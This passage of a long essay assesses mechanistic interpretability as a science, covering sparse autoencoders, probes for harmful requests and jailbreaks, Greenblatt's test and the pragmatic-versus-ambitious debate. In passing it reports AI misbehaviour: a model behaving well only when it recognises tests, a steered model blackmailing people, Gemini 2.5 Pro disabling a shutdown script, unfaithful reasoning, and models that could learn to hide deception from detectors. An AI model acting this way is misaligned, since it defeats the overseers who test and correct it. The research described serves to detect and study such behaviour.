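The score of an explanation *e* is its average error over the questions,

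L(*e*) = E[D(true answer to *q*, answer that *e* gives to *q*)],

where the average runs over questions *q* drawn according to μ. The question is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest score, apart from differences that don't matter. In the example, "A is the mechanism" and "B is the mechanism" both score perfectly if the only question is whether the intact network does the task. If the questions include deleting A alone and deleting B alone, both accounts make an error, and "either route is enough" wins.

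This affects the proposal by Olah and colleagues to judge interpretability by whether its claims are true. Their standard works well for predictions about what will happen when someone edits a weight, because each prediction has one right answer. But several incompatible circuits may pass every test researchers have thought to run, and then the standard doesn't settle which one to believe. The paper concludes that no single explanation of a network is correct for all purposes. If so, researchers can't put off deciding what they want an explanation for. Their purpose needn't be practical, though. A basic scientist could reasonably aim to predict the effect of every deletion in a small network.

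### A prediction about animals

Universality is the claim that different networks learn similar features, so it covers far more than a claim about one circuit. Olah and colleagues found both curve detectors and *high-low frequency detectors*, neurons that contrast fine patterns with smooth ones, in four vision models. They considered this evidence weak because two networks can have neurons that respond to mostly the same pictures without sharing a feature. For example, one neuron might detect fur and the other the body of a dog. A proper test would check whether the features themselves match and whether the same pattern of weights produces them.

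Olah and colleagues also described a bolder test. If researchers discovered a feature in an artificial network and biologists later found it in animals, that would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Some neuroscientists had told them that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate.

Six years later, Ding, Tran and colleagues found something similar in mice (*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, 2026). They showed awake mice 5,100 photographs while recording thousands of neurons in the first area of the cortex that processes vision. Overnight, they trained a network to predict how each neuron would respond to any image. They then used the network to design 20 images for a neuron that were as different from each other as possible but should all excite it strongly, and showed them to the same mice the next day. The network predicted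 that each image would produce at least 85% of the response to the neuron's most exciting image. In the mice, the images produced about 75% on average.

The researchers compared the images to see which features affected a neuron's response and which did not. For many neurons, one part of their patch of the image had to contain a fixed pattern, while the other could contain any piece of a certain texture. In about three quarters of the neurons, the texture was finer than the fixed pattern. Ding and colleagues write that this "closely parallels" the high-low frequency detectors of artificial networks, and they think the neurons may help mice find the boundaries of objects. Olah and colleagues had suggested the same use for the detectors in InceptionV1.

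There are some reasons for caution. Ding and colleagues searched broadly for whatever the neurons might ignore, and didn't present the study as a test of the 2020 suggestion. They were therefore less likely to see what they hoped to see, but nobody had decided beforehand how close a match had to be. The two groups also weren't entirely separate, since Sophia Sanborn, who co-wrote the mouse study, is among the people thanked in *Zoom In* for discussing its connections with neuroscience.

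The predictive network is also a convolutional network, like InceptionV1, so some of the resemblance could have come from the researchers' tool. Ding and colleagues have good evidence against this. Images built from a fixed part and a texture excited the real neurons 86% as strongly as the original designed images, compared with only 31% for images made from a single texture. A predictive network with a different architecture also produced similar images.

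The finding supports universality and is stronger evidence than the anecdotes of 2020. But it concerns early vision, where people already expected similarity, and mice and image classifiers both have to pick out objects in natural scenes. It provides little evidence about language models. Failing to find the detectors would also have barely weakened the theory, because the suggestion was only that they "might be a candidate", with no species or deadline specified. According to Olah and colleagues, even a clear refutation of universality wouldn't have been fatal to circuits research.

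### Lakatos, Feyerabend and Laudan

Imre Lakatos, the philosopher whose dialogue about definitions Olah admired, noticed that scientists seldom give up a theory because one prediction fails. They change some other assumption instead, and they are often right to. So in a 1970 essay on *scientific research programmes*, he proposed judging a series of theories as a whole. A programme has a *hard core* of claims that its members don't give up and a *protective belt* of assumptions that they change when something goes wrong. It is *progressive* if the changes keep leading to new predictions and some of these come true, and *degenerating* if the changes only accommodate facts that were already known.

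In interpretability, the hard core is probably the claim that networks consist of features and circuits that people can understand. Researchers once hoped that single neurons would usually have a single meaning. When many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, researchers kept the hard core and explained these neurons by superposition. At first this only accommodated an awkward fact. But superposition also led to the new prediction that a suitable method could separate the mixed features, and sparse autoencoders did recover many directions that people could label.

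By Lakatos's standard that looks like progress, but the dead salmon results make it less impressive. If autoencoders also find meaningful-looking directions in random networks, finding them in trained networks does little to support the theory. Feature splitting looks more like degeneration, because researchers mostly explained it after they found it. The mouse neuron result is a new fact in the programme's favor, though a modest one. The record is mixed, and people could reasonably disagree about how to weigh it.

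Defenders can also cite Lakatos's view that critics should be lenient with young programmes, which may need decades to start producing successful predictions. One of his examples was William Prout's proposal of 1815 that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine, with a weight of about 35.5, seemed to contradict it for about a century, until scientists learned that natural chlorine is a mixture of atoms with different weights.

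Lakatos's friend Paul Feyerabend replied that such a standard has no force without a time limit. A degenerating programme may be about to recover, so its record this year is no reason to leave it. Any limit looks arbitrary, since someone willing to wait ten years could as reasonably wait eleven. Lakatos accepted that one can rationally stay with a degenerating programme, provided one admits how badly it is doing, but he added that journals may refuse to publish its papers and foundations may refuse to fund it. A funder can therefore use his standard to judge how a programme is doing, but not to decide when to stop funding it.

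Larry Laudan's *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) distinguishes accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it, which means working on it. This distinction removes some of the disagreement. Laudan thought people should accept whichever theory has solved the most problems, but could reasonably pursue one that has solved far fewer if it is making faster progress. A company that releases a model because an interpretability tool found no deception is accepting the tool's results, whereas a doctoral student who chooses to study circuits is only pursuing a line of research.

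The field's youth is a reason to pursue interpretability, but not to accept its results. Hendrycks and Hiscott are talking about acceptance when they say safety plans should assume that interpretability will fail. Ngo was defending pursuit, so he can agree with them on this point. They still disagree about how many people should pursue it. Laudan's answer to that question depends on the field's rate of progress, but Olah and colleagues said in 2020 that researchers had no agreed way to measure progress.

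### How much five years of waiting should count

Feyerabend's problem is less severe for people who think in probabilities, because they don't need to pick a single date to give up. Each year without a payoff can lower their confidence a little. How much it should fall depends on how long they expected to wait.

Suppose someone starts out 50% confident that the programme works, meaning that it will eventually produce a useful understanding of large models. If it works, the waiting time follows an exponential distribution, in which a payoff is equally likely in each coming year for as long as none has arrived. If the average wait is *m* years, the chance of seeing nothing in the first *t* years is e^(−t/m). If the programme doesn't work, that chance is 100%. With a starting confidence of *p*, Bayes's rule gives

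confidence after *t* years without a payoff = p·e^(−t/m) / (p·e^(−t/m) + 1 − p).

If a working programme takes 5 years on average to produce its first result, it has a 37% chance of producing nothing in its first five years. Five years without a result would then lower confidence that the programme works to 0.37 / (0.37 + 1), or about 27%. If the average wait is 30 years, the chance of producing nothing in that time is 85%, and confidence falls only to about 46%.

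| Years without a payoff | Confidence if the average wait is 5 years | Confidence if the average wait is 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 27% | 46% |
| 10 | 12% | 42% |
| 20 | 2% | 34% |

So a critic and a defender can see the same five disappointing years, reason correctly and still end up far apart, because they disagree about how long useful results should take. After those five years, someone who expected a 30-year wait should put the chance of useful results in the next five years at only about 7%. Someone who expected a 5-year wait should put it at 17%, despite now being much less confident that the programme works at all. Expecting a long wait makes it easier to keep believing in the programme, but it also makes the research less attractive to anyone who needs help soon.

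People may also be unsure how long to expect to wait. Someone who started with equal weight on the two waiting times would be 38% confident after five years, with about 70% of that confidence on the longer wait. A defender who says "it will take longer than I thought" can therefore be updating correctly, even though this can sound evasive.

The calculation is crude. The starting figure of 50% is arbitrary, and basic research is probably less likely to succeed in its first year than in its tenth, in which case five years without success are even weaker evidence against the field. The calculation also assumes that everyone will recognize a success, but Potts thinks there have already been several.

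Waiting also provides weak evidence compared with a good test. Suppose interpretability has a 60% chance of passing a test if the programme works and a 30% chance if it doesn't. A pass would raise the patient defender's confidence from 46% to about 63%, and a failure would lower it to about 33%. Either result would change the defender's confidence much more than the five years of waiting did.

### Greenblatt's yardstick

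Greenblatt outlined a test of this kind in his comments on Charbel-Raphaël's post. It measures understanding, not usefulness, so defenders can't object that it judges a young science by its tools. It has roughly four steps:

1. Divide a model, or its behavior, into parts in any way you like.
2. Pick some parts at random.
3. Explain each one by itself.
4. Work out how much of the model's training the explanations account for.

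For Greenblatt, success means that researchers can almost always explain a randomly chosen part of a model well enough to account for 90% of the "bits of optimization" that training applied to it. For a whole model, this roughly means that someone could use the explanation to build an AI that performs as well as the original would have with 90% of its training compute. Researchers must then be able to put the parts together and answer questions about the whole model.

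Matching a model trained with 90% of the compute is a much stricter test than accounting for 90% of a model's performance, because the first part of training brings the largest gains. Suppose a model's error falls by a fifth each time its developers use ten times as much compute, and they make six such increases. (These numbers are invented, but real models improve in roughly this way.) The first two increases bring about half of the total improvement but use only a ten-thousandth of the final compute, so an explanation that recovered half of the improvement would score almost zero on Greenblatt's measure. To match a model trained with 90% of the compute, it would have to recover about 99.6% of the improvement, which agrees with Greenblatt's estimate that success would require "well above 99%".

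He applied the measure to the work on curve detectors, which is among the most thorough in the field. He estimated that this work explained about 50% of the loss (the error that training reduces), and so probably well under 10% of the bits. He added that people's explanations typically performed worse than models far smaller than the original, even though the researchers had chosen what to explain. These are rough figures from a blog comment, but the gap he describes is so large that moderate errors wouldn't close it.

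An explanation also has to be shorter than the thing it explains, or a printout of the weights would count as perfect. Greenblatt's figure of at least 100 million words for a trillion-parameter model assumes ten bits per word and only one bit per parameter. Developers often store a parameter in 16 bits, and counting all of them would give 1.6 billion words, or more than three million pages. No person could read that, so even a successful explanation would have to be searchable, and Greenblatt's conditions include being able to query it.

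Random selection is the best feature of the test. It addresses Casper's worry that researchers look at many parts of a network and publish the few that make sense. It also gives a number that people can track from year to year, as Laudan's rule about pursuit requires. Greenblatt said he would think the field was much closer to success if people could explain randomly chosen parts tolerably well, even if this took enormous labor.

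Even with a score of 90%, the unexplained 10% could contain a mechanism for lying that the model uses only in rare situations. Greenblatt tried to guard against this by requiring that the unexplained parts not be predictably more important than the rest, but researchers would find that hard to check without understanding those parts. Olah and Jermyn's warning about metrics also applies, because someone could raise the score by training a compact model that imitates part of the original without explaining it.

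A low score would be informative only if defenders had said beforehand what they expected. They could name a score and a year, and say how much less confident they would be if the field fell short. They would also have to choose how to divide the model before anyone drew the sample. Otherwise a researcher could try dictionaries of several sizes and pick the one whose parts were easiest to explain.

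## What the foundational work delivered from 2022 to 2026

In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah said that superposition was the obstacle to work on first and that the path to large models began there. The essay named no score or year, but its forecast can still be compared with what followed. For the forecast to hold, researchers had to separate the mixed features of a large model, and the separated features had to make the whole model easier to understand. Critics like Casper also wanted engineers to be able to use the results to do some job better than they could without them.

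### Superposition, from toy networks to Claude

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) was a scientific advance with no immediate practical use. In it, Elhage and colleagues called a representation linear if its features correspond to directions. This definition mixed up two claims, which Olah separated in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of notes that his team asked readers to treat like remarks at a lab meeting. One claim is that each feature takes up a single dimension. The other is that the vectors representing features add together when several features are present, and grow longer as the features become more intense.

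The claim that features are one-dimensional can fail without doing much harm. If a model arranges the days of the week in a circle, researchers can still treat each point on the circle as a direction with a fixed meaning. But if features don't add and scale, Olah wrote, researchers are "back to the drawing board" on questions such as how to think about weights. He had argued that the field could work without settled definitions because they would improve along the way. One of them did improve after Engels and colleagues studied features with several dimensions.

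One early result seemed to have a practical use. David Bau's group found a way to edit a fact in a language model, so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and gave train directions to Rome when asked how to get to the tower. But as Neel Nanda told Wiblin in July 2025, later work showed that if someone mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model would also answer Rome. The edit had apparently left the old fact in place and added a new one strong enough to override it. Nanda still thinks the paper was good science, because it showed that models connect a fact with its consequences. But such an edit is a much weaker way to remove dangerous knowledge than it looks, since anyone with full control of the model can undo the suppression quite easily.

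Sparse autoencoders brought the field closer to Olah's first goal. In October 2023 Anthropic reported recovering features with a single meaning from a one-layer language model. In May 2024 it published results for Claude Sonnet, one of its commercial models, in which an autoencoder found 13 million features. Some responded to the same idea in several languages, and in images as well as text. Charbel-Raphaël was surprised at how well this worked. Friends of his had already tried the general idea without success, so he guessed that computing power had made a difference.

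In July 2024 Olah wrote that a year earlier he would have named superposition as the field's most important problem, followed by scaling, and that researchers had since made very significant progress on superposition. He then listed five more hurdles to clear before the challenge of actually understanding the network. He was optimistic because people can work on these hurdles in parallel, whereas superposition had blocked progress on other problems. By his account, the first part of the forecast was coming true, but the second part now looked further off than the essay might have suggested.

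The number of features is also a poor measure of how much of the model they cover. According to Charbel-Raphaël, autoencoders reconstructed only 65% of the variance in the activations. Variance is a squared distance, so the remaining 35% means the typical error was about 59% (the square root of 0.35) as large as the activations' typical deviation from their average. He thought a model running on the reconstructions would perform very poorly. He also pointed out that Anthropic had used Sonnet instead of Opus, its most capable model, because autoencoders take so much computing power.

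Olah used a different method to estimate how many features were missing. The 13 million features included some for neighborhoods of San Francisco, but Claude also has information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. If each neighborhood has at least a hundred such places, a full dictionary would need at least a hundred times as many features, or more than a billion. These features would also appear less often in the text that researchers use to find them. If finding them takes a hundred times as much text, and the computation needed for training grows with both the amount of text and the size of the dictionary, training would take about ten thousand times as much computation. This last estimate is a rough guess, and a more efficient method could change it. Olah called such features the "dark matter" of neural networks and wrote that, without a breakthrough, it may be effectively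 impossible to find those rarer than some level.

He described the rare features as less important because they are uncommon. That is reasonable if the goal is to explain most of what a model does, but much less so for his own "north star" of ruling out a behavior in every situation. Charbel-Raphaël gave the example of a model that researchers have secretly trained to misbehave when it sees a trigger. He argued that if the autoencoder's training text never includes the trigger, the autoencoder will not find a feature for the deception. He acknowledged that the example might be a bit unfair, because such a model's own training data does contain deceptive material.

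Even the features that researchers have found don't quite match their labels. Anthropic had mostly checked whether a concept was present when its feature was active. In the 2024 notes, the team also measured how often the feature was active when the concept was present. Claude rated 160,000 short passages for relevance to each of four concepts. The Golden Gate Bridge appeared too rarely to give enough data. The features for the other three concepts were sometimes inactive when the concept was present, so anyone using one of them to detect its concept would miss some cases. There was also some evidence that several features together represent a broad topic.

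The autoencoder results are scientific progress, since nobody knew beforehand whether the method would work on a large model. Casper tried to find out whether they were also useful.

### Casper's ten predictions

On May 5, 2024, shortly before the Sonnet results came out, Casper assigned probabilities to ten things that Anthropic's next paper on autoencoders might do. He scored the paper in *EIS XIII* (2024), which he added to his sequence of twelve posts.

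| What the paper might do | Casper's probability | Did it? |
|---|---|---|
| Have people look at what activates features and judge whether it makes sense | 99% | Yes |
| Change the model's behavior in ways that the features found happen to make easy | 95% | Yes |
| Give a hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fine-tune a model through the autoencoder better than standard methods do | 20% | No |
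| Restrict a model to the abilities it needs | 20% | No |
| Find and fix a harmful behavior that appeared in the autoencoder's training data | 25% | No |
| Find and fix a new fault that did not appear there | 5% | No |
| Use the autoencoder to flag unusual inputs | 15% | No |
| Train the model to withstand disturbances to its features | 10% | No |
| Make arbitrary edits to the model | 5% | No |

For each thing the paper did, Casper added one minus the probability he had assigned to it, and for each thing it didn't do, he subtracted the probability. The total was −0.74, and he concluded that the paper had underperformed his expectations. The score equals the number of things the paper did (three) minus the number he had expected (3.74).

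The paper fell only slightly short of Casper's expectations. If the ten predictions were independent, his own numbers gave about a one-in-three chance that it would do none of the last seven things. The actual result was the single most likely one, because every prediction came out on the side he had thought likelier. The list is more useful for showing what was missing. Anthropic had done the three things that show the model has interpretable structure, but none of the seven that an engineer might want done.

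A reader asked why the paper's steering of Claude by turning features up didn't count as practical. Casper replied that the researchers had started from features they happened to find, whereas a fair test would start from a list of edits somebody wanted, and that they hadn't compared their edits with those made by other methods. He admitted that such a comparison would be awkward, since an autoencoder requires a lot of computing power before the first edit. Another reader defended Anthropic's priorities, saying that independent researchers could run some of the missing experiments but not the test of whether the method scaled.

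Casper also worried about publicity. The venture capital firm a16z had claimed in a policy memo that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes. A reader replied that Anthropic had not said this, and quoted Olah telling *The New York Times* that many challenges lay ahead. Casper accepted this but thought sweeping statements, such as the claim that autoencoders "produce interpretable features for large models", contributed to the misunderstanding. Researchers who ask people not to judge an early science by its tools have a particular reason to advertise it carefully.

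Manifold's play-money prediction market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* extended the test to a full year and to anyone's work on a model about as good as Sonnet. It resolved to "no" in June 2025. Three of the ten had already happened, so researchers achieved at most four of the other seven.

Later in 2024, Nanda set up a forecasting question about whether autoencoders or something similar would beat baselines on a downstream task within a year. Forecasters gave this 63%, and Casper thought that was too low. He also made eight new predictions, each requiring autoencoders to compete with other methods. He gave 60% to fixing a harmful behavior that appeared in the autoencoder's training data and at most 20% to each of the others. So even one of the field's main critics expected a practical success fairly soon, which makes the following year's results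 more informative.

### A critic revises his claims

Charbel-Raphaël reviewed his 2023 post around the end of 2024. He wrote that he should have been more charitable about the indirect effects of understanding models better, and that this understanding had "genuine value that I was dismissing". He also mostly withdrew the claim that useful interpretability would be too dangerous to publish.

His main complaint remained that he couldn't name a mechanistic interpretability technique that beat classical methods at a realistic task other than interpreting a model. He also thought that evaluations and demonstrations of dangerous behavior, which don't rely on looking inside a model, had done more for safety over the same period. That kind of work had produced the first major studies of AI deception. But he was less sure of his general rule that people can do better without interpretability, and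 gave it a 30% to 70% chance of being correct.

His own review contains two possible exceptions. In 2023 Schut and colleagues studied the chess program AlphaZero, found concepts in it that strong players didn't know, and taught the players to use them. Casper considered this perhaps the most impressive interpretability research so far, because it would have been hard to do any other way. Charbel-Raphaël thought it was closer to a detailed study of the program's behavior, guided by a look at its internals.

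In the second exception, a project called Sieve, Karvonen and colleagues used an autoencoder to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for searching text. Instructions in the prompt tended to fail when the prompt was very long. The researchers claimed their method worked better and left unrelated outputs almost untouched. Charbel-Raphaël said this might still be a toy example. If the claim holds up, autoencoders have a practical use, though a very narrow one, and his statement that he couldn't name any technique was slightly too strong.

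### A test on harmful requests

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results that Sharkey says helped push the field into a crisis. They reasoned that if autoencoders were ever going to help with ambitious tasks, they should already make something new possible. That reasoning goes against the early-science defense, but the researchers didn't require autoencoders to beat the baseline. They would have considered it a good sign if autoencoders had come close while working in a substantially different way.

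They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2, an open language model with nine billion parameters. They added *jailbreaks*, wording designed to get around a model's safety training, to some of the harmful requests. They also made some requests harmless by placing them inside an instruction such as one to count the words. A classifier therefore couldn't succeed just by detecting violent words. They trained it on 4,046 examples and tested it on 3,850 from other collections, with jailbreaks and harmless instructions that were not in the training data.

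Smith and colleagues compared a baseline linear probe, which could use all the activations at one layer, with classifiers that used only a few of the autoencoder's features. They expected the classifiers to do better on the unfamiliar requests, because a probe that can use every activation can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples, and using a few meaningful features should make that less likely.

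They measured success by the chance that a classifier gives a random harmful request a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| What the classifier used | Requests like those in training | Unfamiliar requests and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| All activations at one layer | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| The best single feature | Much worse, even on the training examples | Below the probe, though close in some cases |
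| About 20 features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the probe |
| The autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations | Lower than the probe by about 0.002 | Lower than the probe by 0.04 to 0.05 |

The last row is the most revealing because its classifier was also a linear probe and could use every feature, so having too few features can't explain why it did worse than the ordinary probe. The autoencoder must have lost information about harmful intent when it rewrote the activations. Further training the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap to the ordinary probe in the main comparison.

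Smith and colleagues found it hard to say why. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of the concepts the model uses, in which case even a perfect autoencoder wouldn't isolate it. Or the model might have the right concepts, but the autoencoder learned them badly or missed some. The dictionary could also represent accidental patterns with as few features as real ones, so limiting a classifier to a few features wouldn't favor the real ones. Only the second explanation clearly suggests that better autoencoders would solve the problem.

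The autoencoder did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. One of its best features for telling harmful requests from harmless ones was a feature for question marks, because the harmful requests were all instructions, so any question was harmless. The researchers removed this and similar flaws before the final comparison, so the autoencoder contributed to the probe's excellent score even though the probe outperformed it. They doubted that they would have noticed the problem using probes alone.

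But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) matched even this success without an autoencoder, finding such flaws by looking at the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe. They also tested autoencoders on a wide range of datasets. According to Smith and colleagues, the autoencoders had an advantage only when many of the labels were wrong or, potentially, when data was scarce. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers, who said they had "really wanted SAEs to win", described how promising results had repeatedly misled them. Each time they worked hard to improve a baseline, the autoencoders' advantage disappeared.

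The two projects weren't independent, since Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both. But other groups had found much the same when steering models and making them forget things, and Apollo Research found that probes beat autoencoders at detecting deceptive behavior. A few results favored autoencoders. An Anthropic team found them slightly better at detecting misuse of biology, where information is spread throughout a request, and another study found them better at recognizing personal information, though not in English-only data. Smith and colleagues didn't think that any one failure proved much, but they worried because a major advance should have made it easy to find cases where autoencoders work best. Their team stopped giving priority to basic research on autoencoders and said that the field was probably putting too much effort into them.

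This is about as clear a negative result for the practical use of autoencoders as the field has produced, but its scientific implications are more mixed. The probe also works by finding a direction in the activations, and its direction for harmful intent carried over almost perfectly to unfamiliar jailbreaks. The experiment is therefore consistent with the idea that models represent important properties as directions, but it is evidence against the claim that autoencoders find the directions people need.

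### The pragmatic turn

By July 2025 Nanda no longer saw a route to the deep and reliable understanding he had once hoped for. Wiblin summarized Nanda's view as a move from a low chance of something incredibly important to a high chance of something moderately important. Nanda thought that identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would still help a lot, as long as other safeguards covered some of the gaps.

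His team at Google DeepMind made this view its policy in December 2025, when it published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The paper described complete reverse-engineering as far out of reach, partly because of superposition, especially when it is spread across several layers. Networks also repair themselves when someone removes a part, which makes experiments harder to interpret. The team noticed that larger autoencoders picked up new concepts from what had been unexplained error, as one would expect if Olah is right about dark matter. Its general impression was that networks contain some clear structure, which accounts for the field's successes, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb on which researchers have made little progress.

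The team's best example of a practical success came from Anthropic. During tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behavior fell unexpectedly to 0% because the model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it did. Jack Lindsey and his colleagues found a direction in the activations that tracked this awareness. When they subtracted it while the model worked, the rate rose to about 8%. Work on the model's internals had partly repaired a broken test that the auditors were relying on.

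There are two reasons to be careful with the 8% figure. The direction might also have contained concepts related to misbehavior, so subtracting it might have caused some of the behavior it seemed to reveal. Google DeepMind thought this unlikely but took the possibility seriously. It also considered current alignment tests highly contrived.

The foundational work's share of the credit is harder to judge. The researchers got their direction by comparing the model's activations on a single pair of prompts. Autoencoders did no better, although a year earlier Nanda's team would have predicted that they would make this kind of task easier. Google DeepMind doesn't count the project as interpretability, because its aim was to control the model rather than understand it. The idea that concepts are directions did play a part, but Olah traces that intuition to old results on word meanings, in which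 "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out near "queen". The audit therefore shows that looking inside models can be useful in practice, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone had to solve superposition first.

The project's origin gives some support to curiosity-driven research. Someone in Lindsey's group wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and it blackmailed people more often. Lindsey finds concrete tasks helpful for checking a result at the end but not for guiding the research. Google DeepMind agreed that this approach had worked very well for his group, but doubted that most researchers could expect the same. It attributed the group's success partly to good taste and partly to early access to new models, where there is a lot to discover.

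Autoencoders have proved most useful when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. In one project that Google DeepMind supervised, researchers studying why models make things up came across features that were active for people and things the model knew about. By changing these features, they could make the model invent an answer when it would otherwise have admitted ignorance, or the reverse. They made this discovery without having to define the features beforehand. The team thinks researchers who already know what they want to detect are better off building a dataset for it.

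Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behavior without looking inside it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would sometimes disable a script that was going to shut it down, even when the user had asked it to allow the shutdown. Nanda's team started by reading the reasoning the model wrote before acting, which showed confusion about whether finishing its math problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Nanda called this result "slightly embarrassing for the fancy mech interp techniques".

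He doesn't think written reasoning will always be enough. In another study, a model gave different answers when comparing the same two quantities, depending on which one the question named first. It wrote out a plausible argument each time and never mentioned the order. In cases like this, people who rely only on the text would get a false account of why the model gave its answer.

In reply to the objection that the most important insights come from undirected research, the Google DeepMind team said that this might be true and that some of the field should work that way, though its members disagreed about how much weight to give the objection. But the team expected too many researchers to choose basic science anyway, because they enjoy it. It suggested that individual researchers check in at set times and decide whether to continue. Its disagreement with Olah is therefore much narrower than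 the word "pivot" suggests, although the team also wants to judge attempts at complete reverse-engineering by whether they help with tasks.

### The ambitious reply

A few days later Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the aim of understanding networks completely. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he compared simpler methods to debugging a program by having it print messages as it runs, each of which gives a small and sometimes misleading clue. A proper debugger shows what the program is doing, and programmers who start using one often find that several of their assumptions were wrong. He also argued that understanding stays useful longer than tricks do, because engineers who know why a safety method works can better predict which changes to future models will break it.

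Gao agreed with Google DeepMind that a field needs feedback, but he thought ambitious research could get it without practical tasks. Researchers can replace a model's activations with the ones their explanation predicts and measure how much worse the model performs. They can also remove everything outside a supposed circuit and check whether the behavior remains. According to Gao, every existing technique scored exactly zero on the strongest tests of this kind, so researchers had to use weaker ones. He blamed this partly on incentives, because nobody wants to do more rigorous work only to produce a paper that looks no more impressive than the last one.

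As evidence of progress, he compared two circuits. The 2022 circuit for working out who received something, which later failed all three of Shi and colleagues' strict tests, contains more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total, and it leaves out the model's ordinary neurons. Gao's team could explain behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and could often understand such a circuit fully in a day. The team also used a somewhat stricter test than the 2022 researchers had. Charbel-Raphaël had written a year earlier that the 2022 circuit was still roughly the best anyone had found in a language model, so the Gao team's result is real scientific progress.

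But Gao's team found these circuits in new models trained to have very few connections, while the 2022 circuit came from a model that nobody had designed to be interpretable. Gao guessed that researchers could extend the technique to existing models, but acknowledged that the technique itself could not scale to the largest ones. He reported that randomly chosen neurons and connections in his models were much less interpretable than those in the circuits, so even these models would probably score low on Greenblatt's test, which picks parts at random. As a next goal, Gao proposed a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model.

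One commenter doubted that "full understanding" meant anything attainable. A model absorbs more detail from the world than a person can hold in mind. Letting people look up the relevant parts for each question doesn't help, because they would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer. The commenter also asked what makes the research ambitious rather than pragmatic if researchers settle for answers that are merely more reliable than those from other methods. Still, the commenter liked most of the projects and wanted them in the portfolio, partly because they seemed likely to work on very different future models.

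Another commenter gave what may be the best reason for keeping both approaches. If developers find a signal that a model is deceiving them and train the model until the signal disappears, they may have removed the deception, or they may have taught the model to hide it from that detector. Pragmatic methods mostly consist of finding such signals, so this problem limits their use. A researcher who understood the mechanism might be able to correct the cause instead. This is a good argument for Gao's goal, but it doesn't make his methods any more likely to achieve it.

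### Does the pragmatic standard select against understanding?

In 2026 the debate turned to how the pragmatic standard affects the research itself. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* describes two scoreboards, one for learning something about a model and one for improving a chosen measure. Both matter, and a project can do well on one and badly on the other. The post predicts that if researchers try to keep both, the second will take over because everyone can easily see an improved number, and learning something will stop counting as a separate result.

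The post's main example is NLA, a method in which one language model describes another's activations in words. Its developers warn that the descriptions can include things that aren't in the activations. They also can't tell which part of an activation led to a given description. If an NLA description says that a model suspects it is being tested, that may be true or fabricated. The post concludes that the method doesn't provide mechanistic understanding and may not be safe to use for monitoring.

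Google DeepMind had anticipated part of this objection. It allows tasks that measure understanding, and its favorite example is the experiment in which researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked colleagues to find it. But the colleagues could also search a dataset that included the documents used to train the goal, and some of the solutions amounted to a clever text search. People could therefore pass even a test of understanding without understanding the model, which supports the worry about scoreboards and shows why the comparison with simple methods was necessary. Without that comparison, the success would have seemed to come from interpretability.

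A better-designed test could address both concerns. Researchers could plant known information in a model's activations and keep any related documents away from the people running the test. They could then count how often the NLA's descriptions include the planted information and how often they include things that were never there. Jonas and Kording recommended the same kind of check to neuroscientists.

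## How long basic science takes to pay off, and whether there is time

Interpretability could be sound science, with better tests of whether researchers understand a model, and still mature after companies have built the systems that most worry its defenders. Those defenders often compare it with microscopy, electricity and astronomy, which raises the questions of how long those sciences took to become useful and whether anyone foresaw their uses.

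### The microscope

Olah and colleagues opened *Zoom In* with the example of the microscope, and suggested that deep learning might be at a similar, "albeit more modest", turning point. They argued that a new instrument can change what scientists study, as when the microscope led to cell biology, which isn't just "more careful zoology". They didn't offer the comparison as a timetable, and reading it as one would weaken the defense, because cell biology developed long after the microscope was invented.

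| Year | Event | Years since the invention |
|---|---|---|
| About 1600 | Lens makers build the first compound microscopes | 0 |
| 1665 | Robert Hooke publishes *Micrographia* and names the cell | 65 |
| 1676 | Antonie van Leeuwenhoek describes bacteria | 76 |
| 1839 | Theodor Schwann argues that all animals consist of cells | 239 |
| 1876 | Robert Koch shows that a bacterium causes anthrax | 276 |
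| 1882 | Koch identifies the tuberculosis bacterium, which doctors can then look for in patients | 282 |

(Historians dispute the date of the invention, and estimates range from about 1590 to 1620.)

Two hundred years passed between the first description of bacteria and the proof that one of them causes a disease. Part of the delay came from compound microscopes, which blurred small objects and surrounded them with colored fringes until about 1830. Doctors also had no accepted theory that gave them a reason to study bacteria, since many blamed epidemics on bad air.

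Interpretability should not take as long as the study of bacteria did, since its researchers can run thousands of experiments in a day. But people looked at bacteria long before they knew what bacteria did. Researchers have used autoencoders to find millions of features, and it may also be a long time before they know what those features do.

Other cases went faster. Olah and colleagues also mention X-ray crystallography, which helped reveal the structure of DNA. Physicists discovered the underlying effect in 1912, Watson and Crick published the structure in 1953, and the first medicine made with engineered DNA, human insulin, reached patients in 1982, 70 years after the physics discovery. X-rays themselves were useful within weeks of Wilhelm Röntgen announcing them at the end of December 1895; by February, doctors were using them to find broken bones and bullets. Because the examples range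 from weeks to centuries, a defender or a critic can find a precedent for almost any schedule.

### What Galileo promised

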